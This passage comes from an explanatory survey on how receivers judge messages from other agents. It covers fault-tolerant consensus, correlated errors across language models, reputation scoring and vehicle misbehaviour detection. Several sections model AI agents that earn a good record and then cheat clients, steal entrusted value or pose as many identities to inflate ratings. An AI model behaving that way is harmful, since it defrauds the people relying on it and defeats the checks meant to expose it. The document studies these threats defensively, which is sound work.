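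The robots in this example all hear each other directly, but robots in a large group may hear only their neighbours. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies whether such a group can still agree, for example on a direction to travel. If each robot averages its own value with its neighbours', a single robot that never changes its value can eventually pull the whole group to that value.

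To prevent this, each robot compares its neighbours' values with its own. It discards up to *F* of the values above its own and up to *F* of those below, where *F* is the number of faulty robots it must tolerate. It then averages the rest with its own value.

This can fail even if every robot is working. Suppose one group of four robots is heading north and another group of four is heading east. Each robot hears the other three in its group and two in the other group, and allows for two faults. Every robot then discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so neither group ever turns.

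This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing five robots. That is enough to tolerate two faults if the robots know the network's layout and can compare messages that arrive by separate routes, but not if each robot uses only what its neighbours send.

LeBlanc and colleagues found the exact condition under which their method works when a faulty robot sends the same value to all its neighbours. For any two non-overlapping groups of robots, either every robot in one of the groups must have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least *F* + 1 robots across both groups must each have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside their own group. A robot with *F* + 1 outside neighbours keeps at least one outside value after discarding *F*. If *F* + 1 robots have that many outside neighbours, at least one of them is working and can bring an outside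 value into its group.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to language-model agents. Each receiver scores its neighbours' answers itself, because a faulty agent could report false confidence.

### What happens when agents fail together

All these guarantees depend on a limit, *f*, on the number of faulty agents. They hold even if those agents conspire, so the mathematics doesn't require faults to be independent. But independence is the usual reason for believing that no more than *f* agents will fail. Castro and Liskov assume it explicitly, and suggest that servers run different software and operating systems and have different passwords and administrators. The limit also assumes that no party can join under several names (a Sybil attack).

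Suppose that seven agents each inspect the database's activity log to judge whether B has stopped, and that each is wrong 10% of the time. Seven agents can tolerate two faults. If their errors are independent, the probability that more than two are wrong is

1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ − 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.026

so the limit is exceeded in about 2.6% of cases.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause. In 5% of cases, for instance, the log arrives late and all seven agents are wrong. In the other 95%, each agent is independently wrong about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. More than two agents are then wrong in about 5.4% of all cases, roughly twice as often as before.

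The shared cause has a much greater effect on a simple majority vote, raising the probability that at least four of the seven agents are wrong from about 0.27% to 5.0%. Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. A group of 31 agents can tolerate ten faults, and if errors are independent, it exceeds that limit in about 0.01% of cases. With the shared cause, the probability of exceeding the limit can't fall below 5%, however many agents take part.

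Agents that run on the same model share an obvious cause of error. Mittal classifies the confident but wrong answers described earlier as Byzantine faults that are neither hostile nor independent. Mittal argues that agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so even a large majority can be wrong together.

### How much different models help

The natural response is to use different models, much as engineers have long asked separate teams to write the same program. The blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) notes that this approach to software is difficult and not always effective, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

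Language models also make similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough numerical estimates. On its main data set, errors correlated at 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model and at 0.59 between different models. If *N* estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

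*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Seven answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and seven from different models about 1.5. Increasing the number of different-model answers to 30 raises this only to 1.65. On another data set, the correlation between different models was lower, at 0.37, so the benefit of mixing models depends on the task.

Larger commercial models show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures overstate how far the models share avoidable mistakes, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes everyone's error in the same direction.

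Questions with known answers avoid this complication:

- On a set of difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at those that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. They chose the same wrong option about 70% of the time, compared with the 31% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison rests on only 14 or 15 questions.
- *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 3,000 features of writing systems. On 172 of them, or 5.7%, all four gave the same wrong answer. An agent that acted whenever the four agreed would have had no warning.
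- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them, but the vote often failed to find it.

The Colombian result shows that a receiver with good test results for each model shouldn't automatically replace the best one with a vote. Voting may not always be worse than relying on one model, though, since the 15 models included weaker ones and a receiver may not know in advance which is best.

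Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models with publicly available weights, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At a 10% error rate, these correlations would raise the 1% to about 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing models from different families helps a little, but the shared error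 rate is still more than three times what it would be with independent errors. Halving both models' error rates would lower the shared rate to about 2.0%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

The measured benefit was even less clear, because models also differ in accuracy. With one type of classifier, same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and different-family pairs 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. A receiver choosing a second agent to check the first should therefore consider the second agent's accuracy on similar tasks before considering which company made it.

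Most of these studies used small, openly available or older models, so their figures may not apply to the newest systems. But there is little reason to expect better models to fail more independently. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable models made more correlated errors, and a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

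A receiver can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues separately gave each model two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't detect the rest because both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the database case, A could use this check by asking each agent separately whether the log shows that B has stopped and whether it shows that B is still writing.

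Using different models also doesn't protect against errors in the information they all receive. If the log is late, seven unrelated models can read it correctly and still be wrong about B. An agent that checks the connection list instead has separate evidence about B, much as a vehicle can compare another vehicle's reported position with its own radar.

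## How reputation systems learn whom to believe

A can also judge B's message by whether B's earlier messages were true. Suppose A has recorded each time B said "I have stopped" and later found out whether it was true. A *reputation system* uses such records to estimate how reliable an agent's next report will be, often by pooling records from many receivers.

### From a record to a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from a standard result in statistics. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the estimated probability that the next outcome will be good is

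(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The estimated probability that an agent's next report is true is its number of true reports plus 1, divided by its total number of reports plus 2. An agent with no record gets 0.5, and one with seven true reports and one false report gets 0.8. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that, before any evidence, every rate of true reports between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They also keep the estimate below 1 for an agent with no false reports, which gets 0.95 after 18 true reports and 0.99 after 98.

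In the migration example, A had to be more than 99% sure, so 98 clean reports are not quite enough. If A can accept only one wrong claim in 10,000, it needs 9,998 clean reports. Shorter records are easier to find but are much weaker evidence. An agent that is wrong one time in ten still has a 15% chance of producing 18 clean reports in a row.

The estimate is an average over all the success rates that B might have. After 98 clean reports, there is still a 37% chance that B's true rate is below 99%, and A would need 298 clean reports to reduce that chance to 5%. For a single decision, only the average matters, because the spread of possible rates doesn't change the expected loss. If A is about to give B thousands of similar jobs, it should also consider the spread. If A knows how other agents of B's kind have performed, it can replace the assumption that all rates are equally likely with a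 more realistic one.

The formula counts how often B's "stopped" messages were true, so its result already reflects how often B has usually stopped by the time it sends one. A should not factor in its prior odds again.

### Using another agent's experience

A may have no record of B but know an agent C that does. Before A can use C's experience, it has to allow for the chance that C's advice is poor. Jøsang's *subjective logic* does this by splitting a record into three parts that add up to 1:

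- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The score above equals the belief plus half the uncertainty. The three numbers together are called an *opinion*, which, unlike the score alone, shows how much evidence there is about an agent. A new agent and an agent with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes both score 0.5, but the new agent has an uncertainty of 1 and the other has an uncertainty of 0.02.

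Let *b*₁, *d*₁ and *u*₁ be A's belief, disbelief and uncertainty about C's advice, and *b*₂, *d*₂ and *u*₂ be C's opinion of B. A's second-hand opinion of B is then

- belief = *b*₁*b*₂
- disbelief = *b*₁*d*₂
- uncertainty = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁*u*₂

Suppose C has given A good advice 18 times and has received 98 true reports from B. A's opinion of C is (0.9, 0, 0.1), and C's opinion of B is (0.98, 0, 0.02). A's second-hand opinion of B is therefore (0.882, 0, 0.118), with a score of 0.941. The 98 reports C received count about as much for A as 15 true reports received directly from B. If the opinion passes through another adviser with C's record, that number falls to about 8.

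A's disbelief in C becomes uncertainty about B rather than disbelief in B, because praise from a known liar is no evidence that B is bad. A must also judge C specifically as an adviser, since an agent that reports its own state accurately may still be a poor judge of others. Jøsang and Ismail add that A must not count the same experience twice, which could easily happen if C and D both repeat what they heard from E.

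### Ranking a whole network

In a large network, thousands of chains of acquaintances may connect one member to another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, combines these chains into one score for each member. A member scores well if other high-scoring members have had good experiences with it. The method was designed for file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered requests with fake or infected files.

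Suppose B has done eight good jobs for A, and X has done three good jobs and one bad one. A subtracts the number of bad jobs from the number of good ones, counting any negative result as zero, which gives 8 for B and 2 for X. It divides each result by their sum, so B gets a rating of 0.8 and X gets 0.2. Because every member's ratings add up to 1, nobody gains influence by handing out large ones. B has worked only with A and gives it a rating of 1. X and Y are partners in a fraud, and each gives the other a rating of 1.

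All four start with a score of 0.25. In each round, every agent divides its whole score among the others in proportion to its ratings of them, and its new score is the sum of what it receives. After one round, A has 0.25, B has 0.20, X has 0.30 and Y has 0.25. A keeps sending part of its score to X, while X and Y send nothing back, so the two fraudsters eventually hold all of the score.

To prevent this, the network names some *pre-trusted* members, such as its founders, and gives them a fixed share of the total in every round:

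new score = (1 − *a*) × score received from others + *a* × share of pre-trust

The table shows what happens if A is the only pre-trusted member and *a* is 0.2.

| | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After one round | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Final | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

X and Y still hold a third of the total because A rates X well. If X did two more bad jobs for A, A's rating of X would drop to zero, and both fraudsters' scores would eventually fall to zero too.

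EigenTrust depends on choosing pre-trusted members who do not belong to a group of malicious agents that vouch for one another. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a group. Attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time when EigenTrust had honest pre-trusted members and 23.0% when it had none. Choosing providers at random gave 14.1%, so EigenTrust without pre-trusted members was worse than no reputation system.

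EigenTrust scores are also only relative. B's score of 0.26 would fall if more members joined, and it is not the probability that B's next report is true. A can use the scores to choose which agent to ask, but not to decide whether an answer is reliable enough to start the migration.

### When a good record is worth betraying

A good record also gives B a reason to be honest if a lie would cost it future business. Suppose honesty earns B an income of *v* per round, and B values income in each round at *δ* times income in the round before. Its future business is then worth

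*δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + … = *δv* / (1 − *δ*)

If a lie ends that business, B profits from lying when the lie brings in more than this amount above its normal income for the round. With *v* = 1 and *δ* = 0.95, the threshold is 19. If receivers discover only half of all lies, the threshold falls to 9.5.

The length of B's record doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose B has done a thousand honest jobs that earned it 1 each, and stealing the customer database would bring it 1,000. The future business it would lose is still worth only 19. To deter the theft, A would need a deposit of more than 981 from B or would have to deny B access to the database. A record built on small stakes is therefore not enough to make a high-stakes claim trustworthy.

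Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail propose giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that many trivial sales can't produce a high score. This makes a good record harder to build, but a seller who has one can still use it to cheat in a sale larger than any before.

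An agent can also earn its reputation in one kind of work and exploit it in another. In a second simulation by Zhang and colleagues, malicious agents did good work writing code and then bad work reviewing code for security flaws. With a single EigenTrust score for all topics, 37.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 21.8% when receivers chose at random. Separate scores for each topic lowered the success rate to 21.6%, about the same as random choice. Their own method lowered it to 2.9%, mainly by confiscating deposits after proven fraud. Without confiscation, 33.3% of attacks succeeded. But the simulation generated the proofs of fraud automatically, and the method's false-positive rate was 55%, so it isn't ready to impose real penalties.

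### Starting again under a new name

The threshold of 19 applies only if B can't return after lying. If B can come back under a new name and regain its full income after ten rounds with none, it loses only about 7.6 by lying.

An agent with a bad reputation can escape it by registering again under a new identity, a problem of "cheap pseudonyms" that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in 2001. In the beta system, for example, an agent with three good outcomes and seven bad ones scores 0.33, while a newcomer scores 0.5. A network can remove the incentive to re-register by giving newcomers a very low score, as EigenTrust does, but this also penalises honest newcomers. Alternatively, an authority can tie each identity to a person or company and withdraw it if necessary, as vehicle networks do with certificates.

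*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines what happens when identities are easy to replace. In its model, an agent has a rating and a length of record, both between 0 and 1, which together determine how much business it gets. In each round, the agent can do the work for a fee or steal part of what clients have entrusted to it. If it steals, it may have to start again with almost no reputation.

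A better reputation increases both the agent's future fees and the amount it can steal now. Gatta and colleagues show which effect is stronger when each job changes the reputation only slightly and the agent posts no deposit. The temptation to steal grows with reputation if

*θ* > *f* / (1 − *δ*)

where *θ* is the fraction of entrusted value that the agent can steal and *f* is its fee as a fraction of that value. The right-hand side is the value of all fees from now on.

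Their standard example sets *θ* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.06. The right-hand side is 1.2 when *δ* = 0.95, so a better reputation makes the agent less tempted to steal, but it falls to 0.6 when *δ* = 0.9, and a better reputation then makes the agent more tempted. In that second case, with their figures for the cost of starting again, stealing is profitable once the agent has more than about 45% of the maximum business. In this model, *δ* is lower when clients come less often, so clients should be especially cautious with a rarely used agent that has an excellent reputation.

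By the same formulas, stealing no longer pays at any level of business if the agent has to deposit 10% of the entrusted value and tying up that money costs it 3% per round. But Gatta and colleagues also prove that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because each additional client becomes less profitable. Agents with higher ratings also make less effort, since they have less to gain from raising their ratings further.

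The model has not been fitted to data from a real market. It also assumes that every theft damages the agent's reputation as planned, so the danger is greater where clients may not notice a theft.

### One agent with many names

A Sybil attack can distort ratings as well as votes, because one agent can pose as many satisfied customers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to John Douceur's 2002 work and describes an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another, so that a receiver sees a popular, well-reviewed partner. In the beta system, 98 invented customers with one good report each are enough for a score of 0.99.

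Creating the identities may be easy. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a reputation system shouldn't count them as independent witnesses. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified owner, so that the system can disregard endorsements from agents with the same owner. Where nobody can require this, a system can look for groups of accounts that behave alike, or make fake endorsements expensive.

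*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach, using only payment records. Its data cover 66.1 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software agents pay for online services. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

To rate a new provider N for buyer A, Anduin looks for a provider P that A already pays, then for other customers of P that also pay N. It treats each payment link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and calculates how much could flow from A to N. Suppose A has paid P $4, C has paid P and N $8 each, and D has paid P and N $1 each. The flow is $4, because all of it has to pass through A's $4 link to P.

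This basic version often gives several providers the same rating. The researchers prefer a version that multiplies the capacity of A's link by the number of P's other customers that have also paid N. In this example there are two, so the link's capacity and N's rating both rise to 8.

If N is a fraud, it can invent customers and have them pay it as much as it likes, losing only the transaction fees. But the invented customers count only if they also pay P, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that N's rating can't exceed what the fraudster spends at providers A already uses, however many identities it creates.

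Anduin's ratings were tested on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. Out of an average of 381 candidates, the preferred version ranked the buyer's chosen provider first in up to 23.6% of cases. The weighting used to calculate the cost of an attack did so in 22.8% of cases, and simply counting shared customers did so in 23.2%. Anduin is therefore about as accurate as the simple count, but more expensive to manipulate. To rank first for all 813 buyers, a fraudster would have to spend $8,259 under Anduin, or 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, compared with $358 under the simple count. Reaching the top five under Anduin would cost $1,661, or 4%.

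An attack on one buyer is much cheaper. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and a fraudster could reach the top of its list for $291. A cost of $291 is little protection if the buyer then gives the fraudster access to something valuable.

The proof also assumes that the fraudster owns none of the providers A already pays and that no honest customer has paid N. A fraudster that first does some honest work, as the men with the painting did, can make both assumptions false. A payment is evidence that a customer chose a provider, but not that the provider's work was correct or its claims true. In 51% of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer paid only once, and some of those buyers may have left because they were disappointed.

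### Ratings that leave out failures

Even real customers may give misleading ratings. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research that found eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also highly correlated, which suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against criticism. Language models may add to the problem, since Reid and colleagues report that the models give praise too much weight when they combine what agents say about one another.

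Missing complaints can inflate a score. Suppose 10% of B's reports are false, but nine out of ten receivers that notice a false report don't complain. Only about 1.1% of B's ratings will be negative, and as ratings accumulate, its score will approach 0.989.

Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use by August 2026 that rewarded receivers for reporting failures, let outsiders audit its scores, and resisted Sybil attacks. Where possible, A should therefore rely on outcomes it has checked itself. If A never found out whether B had stopped, B's report that it had stopped should add nothing to B's record, because counting it as true would reward B for mistakes that nobody noticed.

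### A new model behind the same name

A company can replace the model behind B while B keeps its name and its record. Jøsang and Ismail account for changes in behaviour with a *forgetting factor*, *λ*. Before adding each new outcome, A multiplies the old totals of good and bad outcomes by *λ*, so older outcomes gradually lose weight.

Suppose B has made 98 true reports and then gets a new model that is wrong half the time. Twenty reports later, B's score is still 0.91 if A forgets nothing. With *λ* = 0.9, it has fallen to about 0.55, but this setting limits B's record to the equivalent of ten reports, so its score can never exceed 0.92. With *λ* = 0.99, a very long accurate record can raise the score just above 0.99, but B's score is still about 0.86 twenty reports after the change of model.

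A would do better to learn of the change directly. Zhang and colleagues propose an identity that includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's code and settings, which can cover its model and instructions. If the company replaces the model, the fingerprint no longer matches. In their prototype, an agent usually needed 40 seconds or more to produce a proof that it matched its registered identity, but a receiver could check the proof in less than a tenth of a second.

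Even a small change to the instructions changes the fingerprint, so A still has to decide how much of the old record applies to the new version. If A starts over each time, B may never build up much of a record. With weekly updates and ten reports a week, B's score can reach at most 11/12, or about 0.92, before the next update.

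## What simulations show about detecting false messages between vehicles

A receiver can test a report even when the sender has no useful track record. Engineers have studied such tests in detail for vehicles that communicate by radio, because receivers can check a car's reported position or speed against physics, the road and what nearby cars observe. Real-world trials of attacks meant to cause crashes would be dangerous and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from simulation.

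### What vehicles broadcast

A connected car regularly broadcasts a *status message* containing its position, speed and heading. European standards call this a Cooperative Awareness Message. The car can also send a *hazard warning*, for instance when it brakes hard, and share a list of objects its sensors have detected. These messages let other cars react to things that a lorry or a building hides from view.

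False messages can cause a crash. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a leading car that reports a false speed or position, so that the car behind it doesn't slow down in time.

Each car signs its messages, and a certificate shows that it is an authorised member of the network. But a car with a broken satellite receiver, or one whose owner has tampered with it, also has a valid certificate. The European standards body ETSI covers both cases in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), which defines *misbehaviour* as sending false or misleading information, on purpose or not. To protect drivers' privacy, cars sign with short-term certificates that don't reveal a lasting identity. This makes it hard for other cars to build a long record of one sender, so they depend more on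 checking individual messages.

### Five classes of check

ETSI sorts the checks by what the receiver compares each message with. Suppose a car follows another along a city street and receives a status message from it every second.

The simplest check is for implausible values within the message. If the leading car reports a speed of 95 m/s, or 342 km/h, the receiver can reject the message without any other information. A hazard warning can also fail this check, for example if it announces emergency braking but gives the car's speed as less than 20 km/h.

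Another check compares the message with earlier ones of the same type from the same sender. If the leading car reports a steady speed of 20 m/s but its reported position changes by 60 m in one second, the reported speed and position can't both be right.

The receiver can also check reports against its map and other stored knowledge of its surroundings. A reported position 15 m from the road, inside a building, is wrong unless the map is out of date.

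A car with radar, cameras or laser sensors can check a message against its own measurements. Suppose the message puts the leading car 60 m ahead, but the radar finds a car at 35 m. If the combined error of the two measurements rarely exceeds 5 m, either the message is wrong or the radar has found a different car.

Finally, the receiver can compare messages of different types or from different senders. A car may warn that it is braking hard less than half a second after its status message showed it speeding up. Or two cars may report that they are in the same place, in which case at least one report is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

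### A slow drift

A sender can pass the first two checks by changing its reports gradually. Suppose the leading car is travelling at 20 m/s but reports 20.5 m/s and moves its reported position forward by 20.5 m every second. The speed is plausible, and the change in position matches it. After a minute, the reported position is 30 m ahead of the real one, so a follower that relies on it will overestimate the gap between the cars by 30 m.

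The map doesn't help as long as the false position stays on the road. Radar can expose the drift, because the mismatch grows by half a metre per second and exceeds the 5 m margin after ten seconds. A third car might also expose it. If that car is driving 30 m ahead of the leading car and broadcasting its own position, the two reported positions will coincide after a minute. Without radar or a third car, the follower has no sign that anything is wrong.

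### From a suspicious message to a revoked certificate

ETSI's standard describes how a car can report a suspicious message to a central *Misbehaviour Authority*:

1. The receiving car runs its checks, combines the results and decides whether to make a report. The standard leaves the rule for this decision to whoever builds the system.
2. The car puts the original messages into the report and lists the checks they failed.
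3. It signs the report with its current short-term certificate and normally encrypts it for the authority.
4. It stores the report until it has a suitable connection, such as a roadside unit, a mobile network, the owner's home Wi-Fi or the diagnostic system at a garage.
5. The authority investigates what happened and which vehicle was at fault. It may then have the vehicle's certificate revoked. A revocation list tells other cars to stop trusting the certificate, and a separate list tells issuers not to give the vehicle new ones.

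A report has to include evidence because an accusation is also only a claim. For the car that seemed to jump 60 m, the evidence is the two status messages. The accused car signed both, so the accuser can't have invented them. The authority can use them to repeat the calculation.

Evidence from the accuser's own sensors is weaker. A report that a message contradicts the accuser's radar may have to include the radar readings, but the authority has no readings of its own to compare them with, and a faulty or malicious accuser could supply false ones. When two cars claim the same position, their signed messages prove that the claims conflict, but the authority needs other information to work out who was wrong.

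The reporting procedure doesn't protect the car that made the report. ETSI states that reporting is "not a real time process" and that a vehicle does not wait for the authority's decision. At 20 m/s, a car covers a 40 m gap in two seconds. If the car uploads its report at home that evening, the authority may be able to protect other drivers later.

The standard doesn't specify how the car should react immediately, and no single reaction is always safe. Ignoring a true hazard warning may lead to a crash, and so may braking hard for a false one. *Physics joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reaction for platoons, which are groups of vehicles that coordinate their driving by radio. When a message looks suspicious, a simple protocol breaks up the platoon safely.

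### How well the checks work on test data

Researchers need to know which messages are false to compare ways of detecting them. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first public data set for making this comparison in vehicle networks. It contains the messages from 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each lasting 100 seconds. Between 10% and 30% of the cars were attackers, and all the attackers in a simulation falsified their positions in the same way.

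Van der Heijden and colleagues tested four simple checks:

- whether the reported position was within radio range
- whether an unknown car had suddenly appeared nearby
- whether the car's movement matched its reported speed
- whether it had moved a minimum distance since its last message

| False position | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| The same fixed point every time | The range and minimum-distance checks worked well |
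| The true position plus a constant offset | All four checks did poorly |
| A random point anywhere in the area | The range and speed checks worked well, but the minimum-distance check missed it |
| A random point near the true position | The speed check worked best |
| True at first, then frozen as if the car had stopped | The minimum-distance check worked best in dense traffic |

The constant offset shifted each attacker's reported position by about 290 m but left the movement between messages unchanged. In dense traffic, the minimum-distance check had a *precision* of 0.3, meaning that 30% of the messages it flagged were false. Because 30% of the cars were attackers, a flag gave the receiver almost no information, and its likelihood ratio was about 1. The speed check did about as badly. Like the constant offset, a slow drift would defeat both checks because the reported movement is always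 consistent.

Stricter limits cause false alarms. If an honest car brakes from 12 to 6 m/s in one second, it travels about 9 m but reports a speed of 6 m/s, a mismatch of 3 m/s. The strictest limit in the study was 2.5 m/s, so the speed check would flag this car. Yet even that limit would let a car that reports its true speed move its reported position up to 2.5 m further from its true one every second, or 150 m in a minute.

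The original data set had no sensor errors, which made honest messages unrealistically accurate. A 2020 version, VeReMi Extension, added sensor errors and new kinds of attack. Its project page lists false speeds, delayed messages, replays of old data, floods of messages and Sybil attacks. In every simulation in this version, 30% of the cars were attackers.

The newest version of VeReMi, described in *NextGen* (2026), simulates city streets and highways in and around Ingolstadt, where 20% of the vehicles are attackers. It includes 15 types of attack, six of them new. In *feigned braking*, for example, a car falsely reports that it is slowing down. Other attacks reverse the reported heading, mirror the position or multiply the acceleration.

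The project's overview, VeReMi's *Datasets*, reports that these attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. Several of the changes would make detection harder. The new simulations include cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, so honest behaviour varies more and a detector has to tolerate larger deviations. Detectors are also tested on different streets from those in the training data. A detector that examines only position and speed misses attacks on heading or acceleration.

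Detectors that learn from data can cope with some missing information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) removed 20% of the values in VeReMi messages at random to imitate lost packets and faulty sensors. Its detector scored 0.88 on attacks that report a fixed false position and 0.86 on attacks that report random ones. These scores combine precision with *recall*, the share of false messages that the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1. Both attacks are among the easier ones to detect in the table.

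Because the simulations contain so many attackers, a detector can score well on these data sets even though most of its alarms on a real road could be wrong. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false messages and 5% of true ones. If 30% of messages are false, about 89% of its alarms are correct. If one message in a thousand is false, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, and a car that braked at every alarm would nearly always brake unnecessarily.

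### Combining conflicting reports

A driver approaching a reported accident may receive several messages that disagree. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, developed a method called CREST that combines the messages and lets the car wait if the evidence is too weak. It gives each report a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = trust in the sender × closeness to the event × freshness

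Suppose a car reports an accident from 50 m away. Closeness falls from 1 at the site to 0 at 250 m, so it is 0.8 here. The report is 25 seconds old and expires after 100, so its freshness is 0.75. If trust in the sender is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. The receiver assigns 0.48 to "accident" and the remaining 0.52 to "unknown", which plays the same role as uncertainty in subjective logic.

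A second car, 100 m from the site, now reports that the road is clear. Its report is new, so if trust in this car is 0.5, the weight is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30. CREST combines the two reports as follows:

- accident = 0.48 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.336
- clear = 0.52 × 0.30 = 0.156
- unknown = 0.52 × (1 − 0.30) + 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.508

The last term, 0.48 × 0.30, is the conflict between the reports. Some older methods discard the conflict and scale up what remains, which can make contradictory evidence look convincing. CREST uses Yager's rule, which adds the conflict to "unknown".

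The receiver decides only if the support for "accident" and the support for "clear" differ by at least 0.10. Here the difference is 0.18, so it accepts that there is an accident and changes its route. If trust in the second car were 0.75, that car's report would have a weight of 0.45. The difference would shrink to 0.03, and the receiver would wait for more messages. If it is still unsure when it reaches the site, by default it follows whichever side has more support.

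Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested CREST in simulations with 14 kinds of attack and 10% to 40% attackers. CREST made a wrong firm decision in 5.1% of the cases in which a car had received at least one report, compared with 16.2% and 10.6% for two earlier systems. This measure favours CREST, since a car that stays unsure can't be counted as wrong. But with the default fallback, CREST also missed fewer real hazards (10.0%, against 21.0% and 13.5%) and caused fewer unnecessary detours.

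A second comparison isolates the benefit of waiting for more evidence. When cars used the same weights but had to decide as soon as they had a report, they missed 10.6% of hazards and made unnecessary detours in 9.7% of cases without a hazard. With waiting and the default fallback, the figures were 9.5% and 8.0%. If cars still unsure at the site kept to their route, CREST missed 14.2% of hazards in the main comparison, slightly more than the better of the two earlier systems.

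CREST also limits how much harm one report can do. A report can change the difference between the two sides by at most its own weight, so attackers need a combined weight of at least 0.20 to reverse a correct decision. This barrier is modest, because a single attacker with a weight of 0.20 could reverse a correct decision that only just met the threshold.

The weights are higher for senders close to the event, but the receiver relies on each sender to report its own position. When a quarter of the cars were attackers that hid real hazards and claimed to be right next to them, CREST's error rate rose to between 7.5% and 9.7%. Similar attacks without false positions led to an error rate of about 3.4%. Checking the claimed distance against the strength of the radio signal lowered the average error under false-position attacks only from 8.7% to 8.2%.

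The trust scores come from an earlier system, which *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) tested separately. Cars that pass an event compare earlier reports with what they see, then send ratings of the reporters to a central authority. When up to 25% of cars were attackers, the system identified them better than the two alternatives in the study. When attackers also coordinated false ratings, all three methods failed once about a third of the cars were attackers.

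For CREST, Abasıkeleş-Turgut gave more influence to cars whose past ratings had agreed with the consensus. This made the system more robust, but in the worst case, with 40% attackers, it still revoked 20.7% of the honest cars. Revocation was also slow, coming an average of 288 seconds after an attacker's first false message, even though the simulated radio never lost a message and the authority could reach every car.

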